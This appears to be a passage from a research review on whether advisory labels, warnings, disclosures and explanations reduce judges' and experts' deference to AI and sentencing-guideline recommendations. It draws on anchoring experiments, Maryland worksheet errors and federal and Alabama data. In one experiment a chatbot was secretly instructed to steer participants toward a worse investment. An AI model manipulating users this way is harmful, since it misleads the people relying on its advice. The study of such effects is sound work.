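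On this account, a judge in a hurry should stay closer to the AI's number. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time limits. One study was a weak test because most people given about two minutes to estimate the lengths of 30 rivers answered only 12 to 17 questions, so they spent about as long on each river as people with no limit. But the other three studies limited the time for each question or item. Having something else to keep in mind, known as cognitive load, may matter more than time pressure. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, found stronger anchoring under cognitive load, which many judges with a crowded court list would be under.

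Another possibility is that the judge's view of the burglary doesn't change, but 20 months starts to look short beside 36. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon call this scale distortion. In their experiment, as Rachlinski and colleagues explain, people gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight if they had just estimated a raccoon's. Their estimates of the giraffe's height and of how many grand pianos it would take to balance one did not change. Thinking about the raccoon changed how heavy a given number of pounds seemed, but not their idea of the giraffe. If AI recommendations work this way, a number of months will influence a sentence in months, but a recommendation of "cash bail" will have no such effect because it contains no number.

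Finally, the judge may treat the number as information, assuming that the court wouldn't show her 36 months unless a sensible sentence were near it. If so, the label could matter a great deal, because "advisory" might suggest either that the court doubts the tool or that an expert is offering advice. This explanation easily accounts for the effect of a house's listing price, but not for the effect of the dice.

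The dispute is unresolved. Bystranowski and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not favour either selective accessibility or scale distortion, and that each might explain part of the effect. Röseler and colleagues say that more recent experiments have falsified selective accessibility, although they still expect some version of the adjustment model to succeed. Labelling a number "advisory" would make much difference only under the last explanation. Under the others, the number influences the judge once she considers it, whatever she thinks of its authority.

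### How large and how reliable the effect is

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. The decisions of people who saw an anchor differed from those of people who saw none by 0.58 standard deviations. The difference between people who saw a high anchor and those who saw a low one was 0.91, which is larger partly because high and low anchors pushed decisions in opposite directions.

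Both figures are probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results, and small studies that found little may never have appeared. Bystranowski and colleagues used trim-and-fill, a method for estimating what such studies would have shown from the gap they leave among the published results. Adding 14 estimated results to each group reduced the effects to 0.40 and 0.62. In Englich and Soder's shoplifting case, where the lawyers' sentences had a standard deviation of about two and a half months, an effect of 0.62 would be roughly a month and a half.

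Expertise did little to reduce the effect. Legal professionals showed slightly smaller effects than lay people in both comparisons (0.49 against 0.64, and 0.84 against 0.94), but chance could explain the differences. Experts may also be less likely to suspect that the number influenced them. Englich and Soder's junior lawyers rated their certainty about their sentences at 6.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.8 for people with no legal training.

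*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger review in the journal Management Science, covers 2,601 results from many fields. The average effect is a Hedges' g of 0.825 (Cohen's d corrected for small samples), and it remains large after allowing for extensive publication bias. But about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is weak evidence of the effect in any particular setting.

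The review found that random numbers had reduced effects, or none, which is a problem for the argument from dice. It also found weaker anchoring when people had an incentive to be accurate or when researchers tried to counteract the bias, whereas Mussweiler and colleagues had written earlier that neither prizes nor warnings made any difference. Judges passing real sentences have strong reasons to be careful, so experiments with imaginary defendants may exaggerate the effect.

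Numbers that just happen to be nearby, such as the case number on a judge's file, seem to matter even less. Rachlinski and colleagues cite an experiment in which the number on a football player's shirt changed predictions of how well he would play. But the blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* disputes effects of this kind and notes that David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a meta-analysis and new experiments.

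### The question no court asks

The German experiments had another artificial feature. Before giving a sentence, participants had to say whether the demand was too low, too high or just right. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that no real judge has to do this. Answering the question might even produce the effect, because someone who has called 9 months "just right" would look inconsistent if she then chose 4.

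The experiment with the shouting spectator suggests that the question can matter. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite it as evidence that anchoring can disappear when people don't have to evaluate the demand. Bystranowski and colleagues list two effects from the same experiment, 0.92 and 0.16, which are probably for people who had to evaluate the demand and people who didn't. But across all the legal studies, the question made less difference. Comparisons between an anchor and no anchor gave almost identical effects with the question and without it (0.59 and 0.58). Comparisons between high and low anchors gave 1.06 with it and 0.78 without, a gap that was not statistically significant.

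Imhoff and Nickolaus then ran an experiment without the question. They gave 475 German law students a detailed file on a man who had killed someone with a bottle in a bar. The students read sentencing demands from the prosecution and the defence, then chose a sentence.

When the defence asked for 75 months, raising the prosecution's demand from 105 to 153 months increased the average sentence from 89.5 to 102.9 months. The index was 0.28, or 0.31 when the defence spoke first. The defence had at least as much influence. When the prosecution asked for 153 months, lowering the defence's demand from 75 to 27 months reduced sentences by 17 or 18 months, an index of 0.35 to 0.38. So anchoring does not depend on the artificial question when the demands come from lawyers in the case. The participants were students and the killing was imaginary, but the sample was about 30 times the size of the group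 of judges who heard the computer science student.

The experiment also showed that averages can hide how people respond to competing numbers. The standard deviation of the sentences was between 14 and 21 months when the two demands were 30 months apart, and between 28 and 31 months when they were 126 months apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that most students followed either the prosecution or the defence rather than settling on the midpoint. An AI recommendation in a courtroom would be one of several numbers, and it might sway some judges a great deal and others hardly at all.

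Researchers also disagree about whether irrelevant demands have an effect on their own. Imhoff and Nickolaus say that a 2015 study by Andreas Glöckner and Birte Englich found no anchoring from clearly irrelevant demands. Bystranowski and colleagues list an effect of 0.74 for irrelevant demands in that study, based on 44 participants, and 1.49 for relevant ones. Either way, the relevant demands had much more influence. Englich and Soder's experiment doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it repeated the shoplifting case but not the dice.

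### What carries over to an AI recommendation

The claim that a number sways experts whatever its source is too strong. The evidence from random numbers comes from small samples, and the largest review found that random numbers have less influence than others, or none. But when an AI suggests a sentence to a judge, the number is plausible rather than random, is in the same units as the judge's decision, and comes from a system that somebody chose because they thought it would help. In these respects it resembles a prosecutor's demand or a listing price, and there is much stronger evidence that those numbers influence people.

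The index for lawyers' demands in Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment was roughly 0.3. If an AI's recommendations had the same effect, recommending 36 months instead of 24 would add between three and four months to the average sentence. This is a rough estimate, since the students were not judges and the demands did not come from an AI.

Some of this movement may be sensible. A judge who is unsure of the usual sentence for a burglary has good reason to consider a number based on thousands of similar cases. But in each experiment, people with identical files gave different sentences because they had seen different numbers, so a mistaken recommendation could also change a sentence, even if nothing in the file justified the change.

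The American experiments are the most relevant to the "advisory" label. A judge given an advisory number may reject it but is invited to consider it. The judges who learned about settlement talks were under a stronger instruction, to disregard the number completely, yet it still influenced their awards. A weaker instruction is unlikely to work better. Labels may still have some effect. In Glöckner and Englich's study, relevant demands had about twice the effect of irrelevant ones, so what people believe about a number can change its influence considerably. But an institution that describes its AI as a useful adviser gives people a reason to treat the number as relevant.

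In Dane County, seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, perhaps partly because the commissioner was choosing between a signature bond and cash bail, whereas the anchoring experiments asked for a number. If scale distortion causes much of anchoring, a choice between two options should be less vulnerable to it. A judge's sentence can also shift by two months without anyone noticing, but a commissioner has to change her mind completely to switch from one kind of bail to the other. The commissioner was also dealing with real people and could learn things about them that were not in the formula. Numbers can still influence decisions in real cases, though. Rachlinski and colleagues cite evidence from Maryland that judges' sentences shifted with miscalculated recommendations.

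## Sentencing guidelines that judges may ignore

A sentencing guideline recommends a range of months in prison based on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's criminal record. In some US states, and in the federal courts since 2005, this range is advisory, so judges may reject it. Sentencing guidelines are the best real-world test of an advisory label because some courts have changed a guideline's legal force without changing its numbers.

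### Mistakes on Maryland's worksheets

Maryland's guidelines have always been advisory. A judge who ignores the recommended range doesn't have to explain why, and no higher court examines the choice. Fewer than half of all sentences fall inside the range.

A prosecutor or probation agent usually prepares a paper worksheet for the judge. That person scores the crime and the offender's record, finds the matching cell in a printed grid and copies the range onto the worksheet. Drug, property and violent crimes have separate grids, and the one for violent crimes has 120 cells. The judge looks at the range, writes the actual sentence on the same worksheet and signs it.

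Sentences tend to be longer when the recommendation is higher, but this alone doesn't show that one influences the other. A brutal robbery gets a high recommendation and a long sentence because both reflect its seriousness. A copying mistake, however, changes the recommendation without changing anything about the crime. Two men with the same crime and the same record can then come before a judge with different recommendations, much as if the recommendations had been assigned at random.

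Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used these mistakes to measure the guidelines' influence. They collected 17,052 sentences that Maryland judges gave between 2001 and 2004 to men aged 18 to 35, each for a single charge. They recalculated every range from the scores on the worksheet and flagged the ones that didn't match. Two interns then checked the original worksheets to exclude typing errors made after sentencing. This left 1,714 worksheets, about 10% of the total, that already contained a mistake when the judge saw them. In 1,588 of them, someone had copied the wrong range from the grid. A Baltimore public defender told the researchers that he noticed about one incorrect worksheet a year.

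The method works only if the mistakes are unrelated to how severe the judge wanted to be. Bushway and colleagues found fewer mistakes for common crimes, as one would expect if people improve with practice. In a joint test, cases with and without mistakes did not differ significantly in features such as race, type of lawyer and whether the defendant had made a plea bargain. But drug cases with plea bargains were more likely to have a recommendation that was too high.

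### How far the mistakes changed sentences

Bushway and colleagues split each recommendation, taken as the midpoint of the range, into the part that was correct and the part that was a mistake:

$$\text{sentence} = a \times \text{correct months} + h \times \text{months added by mistake} - l \times \text{months left out by mistake} + \text{other factors}$$

If judges ignored the worksheets or caught every mistake, *h* and *l* would both be zero. If they treated a mistaken month like any other, *h* and *l* would both equal *a*.

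Mistakes did change sentences. Recommendations that were too low were off by about 18 months on average, and they shortened the sentence by nearly 8. Those that were too high were off by about 27 months and lengthened it by about 4. As shares of the mistake, these are

$$\frac{8}{18} \approx 0.44 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4}{27} \approx 0.15$$

In the experiment with German law students, the index for lawyers' demands was roughly 0.3, which is between the two. But the Maryland judges were sentencing real people, and nobody first asked them whether the number was too high or too low.

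The averages combine types of crime with very different results. This table shows the number of days added to or removed from the sentence for each month of the recommendation.

| Type of crime | Each correct month | Each month added by mistake | Each month left out by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | +11.8 days | +6.1 days | −6.7 days |
| Violent | +21.5 days | +12.6 days | −21.7 days |
| Property | +13.0 days | +0.5 days (not significant) | −2.1 days (not significant) |

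In drug cases, a month added to or subtracted from the recommended sentence by mistake had about half the effect on the actual sentence of a month correctly recommended. So roughly half of the link between recommendations and sentences came from the influence of the recommendation itself, and the rest came from judges already agreeing with the guidelines about which crimes were serious. Measuring how often sentences match recommendations can't distinguish these two causes. The recommendation's true influence may be larger, because some judges probably noticed the mistakes and corrected for them, lowering the average effect.

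Bushway and colleagues suggest that courts are reluctant to follow a recommendation that is too long. But only violent crimes show a clear difference between the effects of mistakes that made the recommendation too long and those that made it too short, and the results for the three types of crime don't quite match the overall averages. Multiplying each effect by the number and size of the mistakes gives a change of five to six months in both directions, or shares of about 0.30 and 0.20. The evidence that mistakes changed sentences is therefore stronger than the evidence that low mistakes had three times the effect of high ones.

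Some of the apparent mistakes might have been deals, in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer agreed on a sentence and then wrote down a range to suit it. To test this, Bushway and colleagues picked 1,752 correct worksheets at random and pretended that part of each recommendation was a mistake. Sentences generally followed these invented mistakes about as closely as they followed correct months. They followed real mistakes less closely in most cases, which suggests that these were not recommendations everyone had agreed on.

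The exception is violent crimes where the recommendation was too low. Sentences followed those mistakes in full, as they also would if there were a hidden deal for a lighter sentence. But if hidden deals explained the effect, it should have been strongest in cases with a plea bargain, and it was weaker in those cases, at 13.9 days per month of error instead of 21.7.

The worksheet also goes into the offender's file, where the parole board can see it. In drug cases, each month added by mistake to the recommended sentence lengthened the actual sentence by six days and the time served by about three. For violent and property crimes, Bushway and colleagues found no clear effect on time served. They consider these results tentative. The parole board also knows how a prisoner has behaved since sentencing, which may have helped undo some of the mistakes.

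### Does experience protect a judge?

For property crimes, worksheet mistakes had no measurable effect on sentences. Bushway and colleagues think this is because Maryland's circuit judges have often served first in the lower courts, where they handled many property cases. A judge with that experience already has a sentence in mind and doesn't need the worksheet.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In the circuit courts, the average drug case followed 297 similar ones in the same jurisdiction that year, compared with 10 for the average property case, yet mistakes still changed drug sentences. Bushway and colleagues tested directly whether mistakes mattered less for familiar crimes and found only mixed support.

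There were also just 252 property cases with mistakes. The estimate for recommendations that were too high is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one in drug cases, but the estimate for those that were too low is not.

If the explanation is right, it limits what we can conclude from the anchoring experiments. Experienced judges in those experiments were almost as vulnerable to anchoring as anyone else, but general experience of judging differs from having sentenced the same kind of crime hundreds of times. An advisory label might then protect independent judgment in routine cases but fail in unusual ones, where a judge is also least able to tell that a recommendation is wrong.

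### When the federal guidelines became advisory

Maryland shows how much an advisory number can influence judges, but its guidelines were never binding. The federal guidelines can show what happens when the label changes. In 1984 Congress set up the US Sentencing Commission to reduce the wide differences between judges' sentences. The Commission's guidelines took effect in 1987 and were effectively mandatory. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial and made them advisory, without changing the sentencing ranges.

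In 2007 the Court told appeal courts not to presume that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable, and it allowed judges to reject a range because they disagreed with the policy behind it. But a judge must still calculate the range correctly and begin from it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) describes the guidelines as the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence.

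Mark Bennett, a federal judge in Iowa who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, argues in *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing* (2014) that the guidelines anchor judges in the psychological sense. Many of his colleagues had complained for years that the guidelines were too harsh, yet the average sentence hardly changed when Booker freed judges to give shorter ones. Bennett attributes this to anchoring. Judges read a report on each defendant before sentencing, and the guideline range appears early in it, before much of the information that might justify a different sentence. He adds that people notice biases in others more easily than in themselves, so a judge who has read about anchoring may still believe she is immune.

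Bennett proposes rearranging the report so that the judge reads about the defendant and writes down a tentative sentencing range before seeing the official one. She would then have to ask herself why the two differed. He also wants the report to include other relevant figures, to counteract the pull of the guideline. He argues that any judge could adopt this without a new law or ruling.

Bennett's explanation fits the experiments on judges, but an unchanged average is weak evidence for it. In Dane County, the recommendation changed which defendants got cash bail but hardly changed its overall use. After Booker, some judges could have become more lenient and others harsher without any change in the average sentence.

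Crystal Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, found that differences in sentencing between judges in the same courthouse doubled after the guidelines became advisory. She linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them. Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so the judges in one courthouse should see similar defendants, and lasting differences between their sentences must come largely from the judges. In the 2013 draft of the article, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average got an extra 2.6 months before Booker and an extra 5.3 months after the rulings of 2007.

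The draft also describes a study of ten judges in Boston. Some went below the range in about 16% of cases, as often as before, while others began to do so in as many as 53%. The differences among the judges probably wouldn't have grown so much if all of them were still as closely tied to the range.

Some of the growth in the gap between judges' sentences may have nothing to do with judges' freedom. Yang found that prosecutors seem to decide whether to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences based on which judge has the case. This would widen the gap even if all judges thought alike.

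Yang and Bennett could both be right. Suppose a guideline recommends 60 months for a crime that one judge thinks deserves 40 and another thinks deserves 80. If the guideline is nearly binding and each judge gives it 80% of the weight, they choose 56 and 64 months. If the guideline becomes advisory and the weight falls to 60%, they choose 52 and 68. The average is still 60 and the gap between them has doubled from 8 months to 16, but without the guideline the gap would be 40. Both judges still move more than halfway from the sentence they prefer to the recommended one.

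This example only partly defends Bennett's argument, because it depends on judges' own views being spread evenly around the guideline. Bennett thinks most judges would prefer shorter sentences. If he is right, giving the guideline less weight should have lowered the average sentence.

Yang also found that judges appointed after Booker seemed less attached to the guidelines than judges who had worked under the mandatory system. Both groups see the same range at the same point in the case, so anchoring on that range can't easily explain the difference. Years of mandatory guidelines may have shaped the earlier judges' idea of a normal sentence. The newer judges may also differ in other ways, such as politics, since Yang found that Democratic judges used their new freedom more.

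### Sentencing without a guideline

A few federal crimes have no guideline of their own, which provides some evidence of how judges sentence without one. Most are state crimes, such as child abuse or repeated drunk driving, that people commit on federal or tribal land. The judge is supposed to use the guideline for the most similar federal crime or, if nothing is similar enough, to sentence without one. Judges often disagree about which to do, so some use a guideline for a crime that others sentence without one.

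In the Washington University Law Review, Sam Merchant (2025) compiled 434 of these cases from 2016 to 2021. For physical child abuse, the average sentence was 46.9 months in the 14 cases without a guideline and 23.3 months in the 27 cases with one. Sentences rose fairly steadily with the severity of the abuse when there was a guideline, but without one, some people who had caused minor injuries got five years while some who had caused life-threatening injuries got probation.

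One judge sentenced a man to 25 years for abusing his girlfriend's three-year-old son. Merchant puts the national average for such cases at roughly three to five years, but nobody had published the figures, so neither the judge nor the lawyers could have known this.

For child endangerment, such as driving drunk with a child in the car, the average sentence was instead longer with a guideline (16.1 months) than without one (8.7 months). A single sentence of 120 months accounts for the whole gap. Excluding it lowers the average with a guideline to about 8.1 months.

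Merchant's comparison can't prove that guidelines cause shorter or more consistent sentences. The samples are small, the guidelines were not randomly assigned, and the physical-abuse cases without a guideline were somewhat more serious on average. Plea agreements also settled many outcomes. In 63% of the physical-abuse cases with a guideline, the prosecution and defence had already agreed which guideline to use.

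Even so, the results count against the idea that federal judges would be lenient if the guidelines didn't make them harsh. They also suggest that judging independently can have a drawback, because a judge with no guideline may have no idea what sentence other judges would give.

### One set of guidelines under two labels

Alabama comes closest to a test of the label itself. The state introduced its first sentencing guidelines, which were voluntary, in 2006. In 2013 it made the same guidelines presumptive for many nonviolent crimes, so judges had to follow them unless they could name an aggravating or mitigating circumstance. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, an article in the Texas Law Review, covers all 221,934 sentences that 355 Alabama judges gave between 2002 and 2015. It compares changes in sentences for crimes with guidelines to changes over the same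 period for crimes without them, so that a general trend towards leniency would not be mistaken for an effect of the guidelines.

Average sentences fell by about seven months when the voluntary guidelines arrived and by almost two years when they became presumptive. The voluntary guidelines most clearly affected judges of middling severity, and the presumptive ones those who had been harshest. Differences between judges also shrank.

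A voluntary guideline can change sentences, but the same guideline changes them more when judges must justify a departure. The two effects are not strictly comparable, because the presumptive rules covered only nonviolent crimes. Still, differences between judges shrank when Alabama made its guidelines stricter, which fits the federal pattern of differences growing when guidelines became advisory.

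So the advisory label preserves some independence, and it seems to preserve the most for judges whose own views are furthest from the recommendation. In Alabama, these included the judges the guidelines were meant to restrain.

### Why judges stay close to the range

Twenty years after Booker, about half of federal sentences still fall within the guideline range. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* puts the share at 51.5% of 66,036 cases in fiscal year 2025, up from a low of 41.9% in 2022. Judges stayed within the range in 69.8% of immigration cases but only 29.0% of drug trafficking cases. Without the immigration cases, which made up over a third of the total, the share would be about 40%.

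Many sentences outside the range don't show independent judgment either, because prosecutors often ask for a lower sentence, for example to reward a defendant who helped them. Judges went below the range without such a request in 18.6% of cases and above it in 4.8%. Bennett reports the same 18.6% for 2011, so unrequested sentences below the range are no more common now than they were then, although the mix of crimes may have changed.

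Later figures will be hard to compare with these. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026), sentences reduced under a fast-track programme, mostly for immigration crimes, used to count as outside the range. Since November 2025 the discount has lowered the range itself, so the share of sentences within the range could rise without any change in how judges behave.

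Judges may stay within the range because of anchoring, but they may also do so to avoid being overturned on appeal. Appeal courts may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, so a judge who would prefer a sentence below the range can reduce the risk by choosing its lowest point. Merchant cites the Commission's finding that judges who stay within the range choose its lowest point 58.4% of the time. This figure fits both explanations, because a judge who anchors on the range and moves down only until the sentence seems acceptable might also stop there. But fear of an appeal can't account for the results in Maryland, or for those in Alabama while its guidelines were voluntary, because judges there could generally ignore the range without risk of being overturned.

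Plea bargaining could explain more. In Maryland, about 70% of the cases ended in a plea bargain, and lawyers commonly based their negotiations on the worksheet. A mistaken range could therefore change the deal before the judge saw the file, and the judge might then approve the agreed sentence without giving the range much thought. In that case, the range would still have influenced the sentence, but through the lawyers' judgment more than the judge's. Plea bargaining can't be the whole explanation, because the effect of low recommendations in violent cases was weaker among plea bargains than in the full set of cases.

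Judges may also simply agree with the guidelines. In a 2010 survey by the Commission, cited in Yang's draft, 75% of federal trial judges said the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the mandatory one. They were not endorsing every range in the system, but a judge who likes the system presumably finds many of its ranges sensible. If she would have chosen 60 months anyway, a recommendation of 60 months does not reduce her independence.

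Agreement with the guidelines probably explains a good part of the federal figures, but it can't explain Maryland's, because there judges followed copying mistakes in the worksheets. A judge might have relied on the worksheet for the usual sentence, which is sensible when nine worksheets in ten are correct. But when the worksheet was wrong, she would still have based the defendant's sentence on a number that the guidelines did not recommend for him.

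### How far a guideline resembles an AI recommendation

A sentencing guideline resembles an AI system that suggests a sentence. Before the judge decides, both apply fixed scores or learned patterns to the facts of the case and give her a sentence in months. But guidelines probably have more influence than an AI would. They come from a public commission whose members include judges, and a judge may follow them out of respect for that authority or to keep her sentences in line with her colleagues'. The makers of a commercial tool don't have that authority. Guidelines are also backed by decades of habit and, in the federal courts, by the appeal rules.

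An AI's mistakes may be harder to catch than mistakes on a sentencing worksheet. About 93% of the mistakes in Maryland came from copying the wrong range. A judge with the printed grid could have found them in a minute, and the lawyers on both sides had copies of the worksheet, but many still got through. The judge in Loomis had no grid to check COMPAS against, because the company that made it kept its method secret.

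The Maryland mistakes also lengthened some men's sentences and shortened others'. A model could instead consistently overestimate the risk of one kind of defendant. Even if judges followed its recommendations only about a fifth of the way, as they did with the worksheets in drug cases, each of those defendants would get a longer sentence.

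## Whether softer wording, warnings and explanations reduce deference to AI

When Alabama made its voluntary guidelines presumptive, it changed judges' duties as well as the label, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from each. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only what people read and keeping their powers and duties the same.

The cleanest test would show two groups the same recommendation and label it "advisory" or "non-binding" for only one of them. None of the experiments below does quite this. In all of them, people can reject the AI's advice, and the researchers instead vary a warning, a statement about responsibility, a disclosure of who profits, an explanation, or the form of the advice. Most of these give people more information than a one-word label would, so if a paragraph of warnings has no effect, the word "advisory" is unlikely to have one.

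### The warnings that Wisconsin requires

Since Loomis, any Wisconsin report with a COMPAS score has had to include written warnings about the tool's limits. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. They used fifty past cases for which they knew whether the defendant later reoffended.

According to Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying which defendants would reoffend within two years. The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings into plain language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

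A warning can change someone's estimate of risk without changing their decision. Suppose someone refuses bail whenever she thinks the risk is above 50%. If a warning lowers her estimate from 70% to 60%, she still refuses. A judge choosing a number of months has no such threshold, so a warning could slightly change sentences even if an experiment on bail found no effect.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača eventually got people to follow the machine less by giving them feedback, paying them for accuracy and showing them strong graphical warnings. But participants then departed from the advice more when it was closer to the truth. This made them more independent by the definition used here, but it also made their decisions worse. A general warning that a tool makes mistakes doesn't help people tell which of its predictions are wrong.

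The participants were lay people. A judge might take a warning from a higher court more seriously, but the experiment with settlement demands gives little reason to expect that.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

Calling a recommendation advisory usually means that the person who decides is responsible for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether stating this explicitly helps. They randomly assigned licensed doctors in China to four groups and analysed the answers of 96 of them, 24 in each group. For each of ten written cases adapted from the national licensing exam, the doctors gave a diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could then revise their own.

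One group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and another read that doctors and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. In a third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", reminders about accountability appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group received none of these messages.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
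|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility is the closest of these to an advisory label, and it made no detectable difference to accuracy. Accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9 points lower to 9.8 points higher. That interval is wide enough to include either a useful effect or a harmful one.

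Doctors in the other two groups agreed with the AI more, and revised their diagnoses more, than doctors in the control and full-responsibility groups. They did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, yet the group given reminders at the point of disagreement had the highest accuracy of the four and the other had the lowest. Initial accuracy was similar in all four groups, so the difference must come mainly from which diagnoses the doctors changed. Doctors who got the reminders seem to have been better at telling when the AI was right.

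So the arrangement that improved diagnoses most also increased the AI's influence. That should suit a hospital, where the aim is correct diagnoses, but it might not suit a court that has promised a defendant an independent decision.

Liu and Wu suggest that doctors who share responsibility leave some of the checking to the AI, although they did not measure this. They also warn that reminders might lose their effect as doctors get used to them. No patient could be harmed in the experiment and no doctor could be sued, so it tested a statement about responsibility rather than real liability. Real liability might make doctors more careful or, if Martínez Cristóbal is right about blame, more inclined to agree with the AI.

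### Disclosing who profits from the advice

People might discount advice more if they know its provider has something to gain. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested this in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, using an investment choice with a right answer. Each participant first decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

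If someone invests *x* units each period, and β is the charge per purchase and α the share taken at the end, the final value is proportional to

$$(x - \beta)(1 - \alpha)$$

With 100 units, A gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 and B gives 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, so B is better. With 40 units, A gives 34.6 and B gives 33.0, so A is better. B becomes the better provider above about 67 units. The index multiplies both amounts equally, so market performance doesn't change which provider is better.

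The researchers secretly instructed a chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, to promote one provider chosen at random. Some participants saw it described as a neutral "AI advisor". Others learned that their bank provided it and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which provider they chose.

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. Only 34.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one, and 35.2% did when the bank's chatbot promoted it. Disclosure therefore raised the share by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.0. The true effect could be several points in either direction, but even the top of that range would offset only a fraction of the 29.3-point drop.

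The bank's chatbot also swayed participants who already understood the choice. Among those who had invested enough for B to be better, 87.7% chose B without advice, compared with 47.9% when the chatbot promoted A.

This disclosure was weak. Participants knew that the bank had a stake in their choice but not which provider it wanted them to pick, so they couldn't tell which way to correct. The bank's name may also have made the chatbot seem more expert, which would have offset some of the suspicion. Greubel and colleagues cite another experiment, by Salvi and others, in which explicitly telling people that a product was sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's ability to sell it.

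### Leaving doctors free not to ask

An institution could go further and let people decide whether to look at the AI's advice at all. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this arrangement in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, other resources or neither. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

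Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the quality of the doctor's reasoning. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if those errors did not affect scores on the other half, the gap on the cases with errors must have been around 28 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

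Freedom and training together clearly did not stop the AI from influencing these doctors, because similar doctors gave different answers to the same cases after being offered different advice. The trial can't show how much harm the errors did, since no group worked without AI. If the doctors would have scored 75% unaided, nearly all of the gap is the benefit of good advice. If they would have scored 85%, nearly all of it is damage from bad advice. (Some argue that following wrong information isn't a bias at all.)

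The course and the freedom to avoid the recommendations may still have helped. The trial did not test this, because every doctor took the course and could avoid the recommendations.

### Adding reasons to a recommendation

Explanations should in theory help people to judge independently, because someone who can see the AI's reasons can look for the flaw in them.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested the effect of AI explanations at MIT Solve, a programme that funds start-ups with a social purpose. They asked 72 experts and 156 students and recent graduates to screen 48 real entries to a health equity competition. Screeners had to pass or fail each entry, with a two-and-a-half-minute countdown on the screen. Each person worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's pass or fail recommendations, and with those recommendations plus a written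 rationale.

Unaided screeners agreed with the AI in 54% of decisions. Agreement rose to 73% with bare recommendations and 75% with explanations. Bare recommendations therefore reduced disagreements by a net 41%, and recommendations with explanations reduced them by 46%. In Dane County, the reduction was a little under a fifth.

The small overall difference combines a larger effect for some recommendations with no significant effect for others. Three of the five screening criteria were factual, such as whether the entrant had built a prototype, and two were matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Explanations made no significant difference when the AI recommended passing an entry or failing it on factual grounds. When the AI recommended failing an entry on a matter of opinion, 23.7% of unaided screeners failed it, compared with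 44.0% of those who saw only the recommendation and 55.5% of those who also saw the reasons. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

A claim that there is no prototype is easy to check against the application, but an opinion that the entry is weak is harder to check, and a fluent paragraph can make it seem well founded. GPT-4's paragraphs did not record how it had reached its recommendations. Lane and colleagues describe them as plausible text that the model generated along with its answers.

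When the AI gave factual reasons for failing an entry, screeners who clicked around the entry more were more likely to overrule the AI. Closer attention may have made them more independent, or those who already disagreed may have looked for evidence to justify themselves.

The explanations increased agreement with the AI but don't seem to have led to better choices. In the 2025 paper, screeners who saw bare recommendations picked better entries, as rated by outside judges, than unaided screeners or those who saw explanations. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than with none, but that the explanations did not improve quality. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), summarising the newest version, again reports that bare recommendations improved decisions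 and the same recommendations with explanations did not.

The versions differ on whether people with explanations did better than people with no AI, but none attributes any improvement to the explanations. A likely reason, given in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, is that explanations made screeners especially willing to follow the AI's rejections, including those of entries that an independent panel thought should go forward.

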